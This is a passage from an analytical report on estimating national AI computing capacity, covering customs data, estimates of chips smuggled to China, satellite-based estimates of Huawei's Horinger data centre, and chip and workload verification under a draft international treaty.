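Customs offices mostly record the value of goods, so analysts need a price per chip to estimate quantities. If a country imports $10 billion of AI servers and re-exports $4 billion worth to its neighbours, it keeps $6 billion worth. Nvidia's large Blackwell servers cost roughly $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, according to You and colleagues, so the country has gained between 120,000 and 150,000 chips. If the servers were an older, cheaper type, it would have gained more chips but probably less computing power.

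The customs categories are also much broader than AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* shows that world imports of processors and controllers, the category that covers many AI chips, fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled at about the same time. A fall in orders for other processors had outweighed the growth in AI chips, so an analyst has to use narrower categories and guess what share of each is AI hardware. The largest importer in 2023 was Hong Kong, which re-exports most of its imports, so counting imports alone would attribute many chips to Hong Kong that ended up elsewhere.

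Taiwan's exports to Malaysia show how hard it can be to tell where a shipment ends up. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million the year before that. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* suggested that Malaysia was either building cloud data centres or serving as a stop on the way to China, and Taiwan's export records look the same in both cases.

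### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the paper estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

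The diversion estimate starts from cases totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, drawn from indictments and press reports. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the chips did. The other case is a reported shortfall of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, so Epoch AI discounts them.

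It then scales the total up to account for undiscovered smuggling, and this step creates most of the uncertainty. It assumes a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives the range as 10% to 60%. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, a rate of 80% implies 125,000 in total and a rate of 10% implies a million. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are not obviously similar to chip smuggling. The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

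The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, the inputs are 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Journalists supplied much of the evidence. The Wall Street Journal, for example, counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and raises the total to include the rest. The resulting estimate has a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

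The two medians are fairly close, which is encouraging, but the combined range looks too narrow. It starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either estimate, although no new evidence went into it. Epoch AI produced it by repeatedly drawing a value from each estimate and averaging the two. Averaging cancels out independent errors, but these estimates probably include some of the same chips, and both rely partly on the same few press reports, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

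Other analysts have reached similar numbers, though the estimates are not fully independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from that figure and put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Much of the gap between ChinaTalk's 452,000 and Epoch AI's 660,000 comes from the mix of chips, as Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were of the newer and faster Blackwell generation.

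China's total depends heavily on which figure in the range is used. According to the report, 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China bought legally or made, which puts the legal supply at roughly 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then be 19% of China's computing power at the low end of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end, where export controls would cover less than half of the supply they are meant to limit.

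Trade records are a separate source of evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. With the same mix of models, these would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. They may include chips from the known cases, so the two estimates should not be added together.

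Such gaps can have innocent causes. Importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they are going, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can show up in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Import values also tend to include freight and insurance, though these could not explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. The gap is a good reason to investigate Malaysian shipments, but it isn't a measure of how much was smuggled.

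### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants use the neutral term "material unaccounted for" to describe a gap between a plant's records and its measured stock, like the missing kilogram of plutonium in the earlier example. Inspectors then have to decide whether the gap is too big to be measurement error.

The Megaspeed case is the closest equivalent for chips. Reporting quoted by Epoch AI says that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 and that Nvidia's staff catalogued about 86,000 at its sites:

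136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for.

This is proper material accounting, with recorded additions and a physical count, but it still can't show where the missing chips are. They may be in a warehouse or at another site, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

The estimate of 660,000 differs in that it includes no physical count of the chips in China and assumes both that chips were smuggled and where they went. Its main input, the detection rate, also can't be calibrated the way a plant calibrates its scales. A plant can weigh a known kilogram a hundred times to learn how far its readings stray, but analysts can't work out what share of smuggling is detected without knowing how much smuggling there is.

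Smuggled chips are too small a share of the world's stock to estimate by subtracting every chip with a known owner from world production. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the stock, so every other figure in the calculation would have to be accurate to well within 3%. A 10% error in a world total of 20 million is 2 million H100-equivalents, three times the smuggled quantity. A register of chips, backed by inspections, could supply the missing physical counts.

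Chip accounting can tolerate larger losses than nuclear accounting, where eight kilograms of missing plutonium may be enough for a bomb. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. If they had all gone to China, they would add about 6% to its computing power, which matters for export controls but would hardly change the balance between China and the United States.

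### Location, ownership and use

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 chips and rents all of them to a Chinese AI company. Customs records would place the chips in Malaysia and the owners dataset would assign them to the United States, but the Chinese company would be using them to train its models and serve Chinese users. According to Epoch AI, American export rules generally permit this, subject to restrictions on what the chips are used for and checks against sanctions lists.

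All three countries have some power over the site. Malaysia can cut off the electricity or send in the police. The United States can order the owner to end the contract. China can use the chips as long as neither objects, so its access is secure in peacetime but not in a crisis. The 100,000 chips should therefore be included in an estimate of what Chinese companies can do this month, but not in an estimate of what China could mobilise in a war. American officials couldn't simply count the chips as their own either, since the site depends on Malaysian electricity and law.

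Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar splits throughout the industry. They link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. They caution that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its factories establishes government control.

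Leading AI companies also commonly rent their computing. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, and a table from Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and Anthropic as its user. Both companies are American, so counting the data centre by owner or by user gives the same national total.

Use is the hardest of the three to count, because cloud companies seldom publish who rents what. ChinaTalk tried to include it in a supply-side estimate by adding the chips that Chinese companies can reach remotely to those inside the country, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is about 900,000 more than the roughly 1.9 million implied by Epoch AI's figures for legal and smuggled chips. Chips abroad presumably explain part of the difference, but ChinaTalk lists remote access and smuggling as its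 two largest uncertainties and is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

### Four figures for China's share

Analysts' estimates of China's share of AI computing range from 5% to 24%. The highest estimate comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million at the end of 2025.

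| China's share | Period | What it is a share of | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | Location |
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | World computing power, without smuggled chips on China's side | Owner |
| About 10% | 2022 to October 2026 | World computing power, from customs and production data | Location |
| 24% | End of 2025 | Number of chips in China and the United States only | Country |

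Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock. The world total already includes them because Nvidia sold them, so counting them as China's raises its share from about 5% to about 8%. Customs data can capture some of them without proof of a crime. For example, China recorded servers arriving from Malaysia that Malaysia did not record sending. The remaining two percentage points could come from rounding, the different periods or errors in the customs categories.

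The 24% is high for two reasons. CSIS compared only the United States and China, while the customs figure is a share of the world total. If the United States has 72% and China 10%, China's share of the two-country total is 10 ÷ 82, or about 12%. Most of the gap comes from counting chips instead of computing power. For 24% of the chips to provide 12% of the computing power, the average chip in China has to be about 43% as fast as the average chip in the United States.

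The roughly 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's estimate and the 1.25 million Huawei chips that You et al. count for 2024 and 2025 come to about 930,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.34 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled, and these average 1.4 H100-equivalents each, four times the average for the legal ones. Counting chips therefore overstates China's total compute and understates the importance of smuggling.

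The 15% is the least reliable of the four as a national share, since it covers only the clusters that researchers happened to find. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same dataset, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China reveals so little about its computing. It would be natural to conclude that China's true share must be higher than 15%. But the dataset also misses clusters elsewhere, and a lower bound on China's computing power is not a lower bound on its share. If China really had 8% of the world's computing power and the researchers had found Chinese clusters at twice the rate of others, its share of the dataset would be

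(8 × 2) ÷ (8 × 2 + 92) = 15%.

Epoch AI reports that China's share was also falling during this period, so a figure for May would tend to be higher than one for December. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, adds that many of the clusters are open to customers elsewhere, so a cluster's location does not show who uses it.

The customs figure is the most useful of the four for an agreement that limits chips on each country's territory, although customs categories would need to be much more precise. The ownership figure suits a government that wants to know which companies it can give orders to. China's official total for the end of 2025 is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That falls between the 1.2 million that Epoch's figures imply without smuggled chips and the 1.9 million they imply with them, so it doesn't help to choose between the estimates.

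### A count that is a year old

All these figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so even a perfect census at the end of 2024 would have counted a third of what existed a year later. At the more recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, that share would be 38%.

Inference capacity is growing faster still. Epoch AI's index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed, shows that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A year-old count would therefore include only 22% of current capacity. Since OpenAI's proposed measure of national strength is about inference, it would go out of date even faster than a count of H100-equivalents.

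National shares change more slowly than totals, but they still change. If China had 5% of the world's computing power and doubled its stock in a year while the world's grew 2.6 times, its share would fall to 3.8%. A negotiator using the year-old figures would overestimate China's share by about 30% and underestimate its stock by half.

Retirement matters much less, at least for now. Epoch AI does not subtract old chips from its totals, and growth makes this a small error. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that of the year before, each earlier year's sales are only 40% of the next year's, and the share of all sales that is more than three years old is

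0.4³ = 6.4%.

Even if every chip broke down after exactly three years, the total would be only about 7% too high. You et al. think a typical life is three to six years, so the real error is probably smaller. The error would be larger for a country whose purchases grow slowly. If purchases grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, about 30% of the computing power ever bought would be more than three years old.

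This would become a serious problem under a treaty that stopped the growth. Say a country agreed to a freeze and from then on bought a million chips a year to replace old ones. After ten years it would have bought ten million, but three million would be running if chips lasted three years, and six million if they lasted six. Sales records would be the same in both cases, so the country could secretly keep its old chips running. Inspectors would have to check that it had scrapped them.

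## Measuring one site from outside, with Huawei's Horinger data centre

Sales and customs records can place a chip with a company or in a country, but rarely in a particular building. In November 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a single site, Huawei's data centre in the Horinger New Area, a development district in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 MW of IT power (the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads) and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI did not need access to the site, so the estimate is an example of what one government could learn about another's data centre without permission.

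### From rooftops to chips

Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three zones of the campus, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone probably holds ordinary computers and excluded it from their analysis. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South.

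Epoch AI then looked for signs that these buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments and a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI judged from such signs that one building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August. The fourth was complete but idle, and should open in December.

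The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a building's cooling capacity has to match its computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the formula

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, and a permit document implies almost the same figure. The overhead for a company like Google should be between 1 and about 1.2, and dividing the capacity by it gives an IT power between 175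 and 210 MW.

The model gives 286 MW for the four buildings at Horinger. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, to get about 217 MW. Excluding the idle building leaves 170 MW.

The next step is to work out which chips use this power. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei installs its own Ascend chips about four months after their date of sale. Given its estimated sales over time, the three running buildings would hold about 105,000 of the newer 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. This works out to

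170 MW ÷ 113,000 chips ≈ 1,500 watts per chip,

including each chip's share of the memory, ordinary processors and network equipment. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100-equivalents, so the 910Cs come to 105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000, nearly the whole total.

### The error at each step

Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause very large errors in power estimates. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An error this large is easy to catch, but one that added 50% to the estimate might go unnoticed.

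Even when the type of cooling unit is right, its real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in others they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data, so some of the agreement comes from the tuning. The sites in the database are also mostly American, and Chinese operators may size their equipment differently.

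Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the capacity of Horinger's electrical substation suggests 304 MW and the backup generators suggest 230 MW. Both rough checks are reasonably close to 286 MW. But if the 304 MW supplies the whole site, including cooling, the usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 between total power and IT power would leave only 217 to 253 MW for the computers.

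The 76% occupancy rate is a weaker input because it describes the whole district, where The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* counts 62 computing centres. Huawei could easily fill its halls faster or more slowly than the average. The estimate rises to about 107,000 H100-equivalents if its racks are full and falls to 53,000 if they are half full.

The 910C's rated speed is more certain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives a 384-chip system a 16-bit speed of 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 0.78 × 10¹⁵ per chip. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵, so a 910C has about 79% of its speed, close to the 76% that Cottier and Bye use. Both figures probably come from Huawei's own specifications, so they don't show the chips' performance in practice.

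The table changes one assumption at a time. The value of 0.6 is invented and represents a 910C that performs worse than its specifications suggest. The last two rows keep the power at 170 MW but replace the chips. One uses the ratio of computing power to electrical power in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW. The other uses SemiAnalysis's estimate, as reported by Xataka, that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient.

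| Assumption changed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None (the published estimate) | 81,000 |
| Each 910C is worth 0.6 of an H100 | 64,000 |
| Racks half full, or completely full | 53,000 or 107,000 |
| IT power lower or higher by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 or 113,000 |
| Google's mix of chips at Omaha | 143,000 |
| Nvidia's newest chips | About 200,000 |

The type of chip matters most, and satellite images don't show it. This is not a serious problem at Horinger, because Huawei owns the site and has an obvious reason to use its own chips. It is a bigger problem at the campus in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, also in Inner Mongolia, where the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance. The estimate for that campus assumes all the chips are 910Cs. If some came from Nvidia, the same buildings could hold much more computing power.

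The ratio of computing to power varies even with similar chips. The VNET estimate of 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW is about 17% more per megawatt than Horinger's. The 8,000 older chips at Horinger can explain only part of the difference, so the rest presumably comes from different assumptions about the power each chip needs. Huawei's next building at Horinger, due in 2028, should use its newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI expects it to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% less per megawatt than the current buildings. An estimate that assumed newer chips always do more with the same power would therefore be far too high for that building.

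Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for the site today. Uncertainty about power explains much of that range. If the errors are lognormal, an 80% chance that the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 means a 90% chance that it is within about 1.54. With everything else certain, the range would be 53,000 to 125,000, about two-thirds as wide as the published one. The top of the published range is also the central estimate for early 2028, so the site could already have the capacity that Epoch AI expects it to have in more than a year.

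Even at 141,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would still have only about 12% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the American site. Comparing the two by power alone would understate the gap. If Colossus 2's chips do 2.5 times as much computing per watt, Horinger has about 18% of its power but only 7% of its computing capacity.

### What the images leave out

A turning fan shows that something in the building is producing heat, but not how many racks are full or whether the chips are training a model, answering questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei documents, which describe servers designed mainly for large models, that much of the campus is for AI, though they think it likely serves a wide range of users and applications. If a third of the power in the three buildings went to ordinary cloud services, the estimate would fall from 81,000 to 54,000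 H100-equivalents.

Users are even harder to identify than chips, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use. Anyone calculating national inference compute can therefore get a rough chip count from the images and some evidence that the chips have power, but almost nothing on utilisation or the share available for inference.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to work out from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that cameras can't see chips indoors, but argues that images are still useful for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Heim and Pilz were right that the type of chip is hard to identify. Comparisons with reference values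 are fairly encouraging for power capacity, although actual consumption is still difficult to see.

Images are better for checking a specific claim about something outdoors. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. After complaints xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. This resembles arms control, in that outsiders counted visible objects against an agreed limit and the owner removed the excess. But turbines are much easier to count than chips, and the critics knew where to look.

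### Finding sites that nobody has declared

A government that wants to limit a rival's computing also has to account for sites it doesn't know about. The best published evidence is the growth of Epoch AI's database. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026, Independent Analysis* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44% of that power. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because the world total and the capacity of each site are both estimates.

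This 46% is not the chance of finding a secret site. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and its researchers prioritise large ones, so some of the missing 54% is probably not hidden. But most of the sites they found had owners who were not trying to hide them, and the researchers usually found them through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. There is no published figure for how often outsiders would find a data centre whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

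A large site still leaves a lot of evidence. Land clearing is visible even in free, low-resolution images. A data centre needs a substation and usually has rows of backup generators, which help distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the chillers needed to keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. Suppliers and officials also leave records. At Horinger, a local government notice was part of the evidence that the fourth building was complete.

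These signs do not always appear. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and substations in China are often indoors. Researchers sometimes use drones to photograph American sites in infrared, which a foreign government could hardly do over Inner Mongolia. Intelligence agencies have better satellite imagery than Epoch AI can buy, and can intercept communications or recruit informants, so they can probably find more than Epoch's figures suggest.

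Finding unknown data centres across a whole country is also harder than studying one at a known address. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to a report from the Federation of American Scientists. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so imaging the whole country once would cost at least $144 million, and images sharp enough to count fans would probably cost far more. Analysts could save most of this by looking only near large power lines and known computing hubs, but they would miss sites elsewhere. Satellite images are also poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, according to the same report.

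Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. A data centre below about 50 to 100 MW may sit in an existing building, perhaps in a city, without the rows of equipment that make a large campus recognisable. It may also share the building with banks or telephone companies, so an observer can't tell from the total power or the cooling how much AI computing is inside. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing.

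Counts of data centres are incomplete even in the United States, where permits are public. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes a Harvard-led study that found 403 very large data centres. The 142 in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since they have different denominators and Dominion's may include smaller sites. The study's figures are still probably too low, because it left out sites that the researchers could not verify.

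Even a careful search may have missed a large site in China. Cottier and Bye looked at the major hubs and found only two sites, VNET's campus and Huawei's at Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site and switched part of it on. The running part may be smaller than Horinger, or the site may be in the database under another name. Otherwise, Cottier and Bye missed one of the largest data centres in China.

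Spreading computing over many small sites has a disadvantage for a state that wants to hide it. Suppose it splits Horinger's 170 MW among 17 buildings of 10 MW each, and a rival has an independent 20% chance of identifying each one. The chance that the rival finds at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁷ ≈ 98%.

On average it would find only three or four of the 17, which would tell it little about the total. But under a treaty that required states to declare every site, finding one would prove a violation. If the chance of detecting each building were only 2%, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 29%, so the result depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

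Splitting the chips across sites also harms inference less than training, so satellites are better at finding the sites most useful for training than at checking a country's total inference compute.

### The comparison with missile silos

Missile silos are much easier to monitor by national technical means. Under the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and other remote monitoring to check each other's missile launchers, and promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal their forces from it. Silos suit this monitoring because they can't move, have a recognisable design, have no civilian use and number only in the hundreds. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction in northern China, many arranged in grids with about three kilometres between silos.

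Data centres are as immobile as missile silos, but far more numerous and varied, and most have a legitimate commercial purpose. A new silo in the desert is evidence of a new missile launcher whatever its owner says, but a new data centre in Inner Mongolia could belong to a bank. A treaty could ban deliberate concealment, as SALT I did, and require owners to leave cooling equipment uncovered, but analysts would still have to work out which buildings matter.

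Silos can also be empty, and the images from 2021 could not show how many would eventually hold missiles. But an analyst who assumes one missile per silo has a firm upper limit on the number of missiles. The limit for a data centre rises with every new generation of chips. If Huawei replaced the chips at Horinger with ones 2.5 times as efficient, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents with the same cooling towers and the same 170 MW. Satellite images similarly could not show how many warheads a missile carried, because the silo looked the same whether there was one or ten. New START dealt with this by letting inspectors visit the bases and count the warheads.

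## Checking chips and workloads under a draft treaty

No state has agreed to let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might do it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) even drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades, and accept that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty today.

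The draft treaty limits training. To enforce that limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, so the draft is a good test of how much of a country's computing they could verify. It isn't designed to measure national inference compute, because it leaves countries largely free to run the models they already have.

### The limits and the inspectors

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs are free of oversight. Further training of models that existed before the treaty may use at most 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the most the draft allows for any run. The 29-day training run in the first section was a hundred times that maximum.

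Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with undeclared chips could therefore do a small run that should have had approval, but a run large enough to be banned would take years.

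A cluster also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s. This matters for chips such as Nvidia's H20, which has more memory than the H100 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. A limit on speed alone would let somebody keep about 106 H20s without declaring them, but fewer than 17 are enough to exceed the memory limit.

Better algorithms would quickly make the trigger less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Keeping the same protection would mean lowering the trigger from 16 to about five after one year and two after two years, when it would cover some home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips.

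A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council would sit above it, initially with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Governments could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either member could keep inspectors out of a site on its own territory, though refusing would look suspicious.

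### Registering one data centre

Suppose a company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, its government would have to register the site, listing the type, number and location of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The government would have to update the entry at least every 90 days. The company would keep its chips, and a site this large could usually stay where it is. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 chips would have to move them into larger monitored facilities and use them remotely.

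An appendix to the draft sets a different timetable, in which monitoring starts on the first day for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. It allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's 120 days for all clusters. The longer timetable seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues think that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

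The register is unverified until inspectors compare it with other records. Chipmakers and server companies would hand over several years of sales records, and international inspectors would check samples of them. For a single site, the comparison works like the plutonium accounting described earlier. If the company bought 20,600 chips, returned 300 under warranty, moved 150 to another declared site and destroyed 50 under supervision, it should have 20,100. If inspectors find 20,000, then 100 chips are missing. That is only 0.5% of the site's chips, but it is six times the size of the smallest cluster that owners must declare under the treaty. The company can't explain the gap by saying that the chips broke, because the draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

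Records should be better for new chips than for old ones, because inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed a register, and sales records don't name the current owners of smuggled chips.

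Inspectors don't have to read all 20,000 serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose checking that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The chance of noticing falls to 78% if 100 chips are missing, and to 21% if only 16 are missing. To have a 95% chance of noticing 16 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,400 chips, or a sixth of the site. Sampling therefore catches large diversions efficiently but is a poor way to enforce a limit as low as 16 chips.

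A serial number on a label is also weak evidence of which chip it is attached to. Ansari mentions a possible solution called a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response is unique to each chip because of tiny variations in manufacturing. The response would be much harder to copy than a printed number, but the method's security and practicality need more research.

After counting the chips, inspectors would use seals and cameras to check that the count was still valid. The IAEA already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras, so inspectors would have plenty of experience with them. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a server, but a broken one shows that somebody did. If the company wanted to move chips, its government would have to give 14 days' notice and get permission, and inspectors could watch. Any unannounced shipment would therefore be a violation, regardless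 of the company's paperwork.

### Chip location checks

Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km from the server. A slow network can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because delays only lengthen the round trip and make the chip seem further away.

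Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could do the signing. In April 2026, Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Versions built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still need research and development.

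Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and put secure on-chip location checks at least two years away, mostly because they assume the cheater would be a rich state that has the chips. If that state extracted a chip's secret key, the location evidence would be worthless. A smuggler has fewer resources, so a software check might be good enough for export controls long before it is good enough for a treaty between the United States and China.

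At a declared site that already has cameras and resident inspectors, a location check would add little, since it only places a chip within a circle 300 km or more across. It would be more useful for chips in countries without inspectors. Ansari also describes "region locking", which disables a chip that can't prove its location. That would make the check a means of enforcement, and the chip's owner might object to it much more strongly.

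### Telling training from inference

Even a perfect register can't show what the chips are doing. The 20,000 chips in the example, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. An inspector who visited once a month would almost certainly miss a run that short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of chip use.

Power meters are the simplest tool. An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load, so 20,000 use about 14 MW. If the meter shows close to zero, the chips are off, which is useful to confirm because the draft requires owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. A high reading is less informative, because a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run. Heat readings give similar information.

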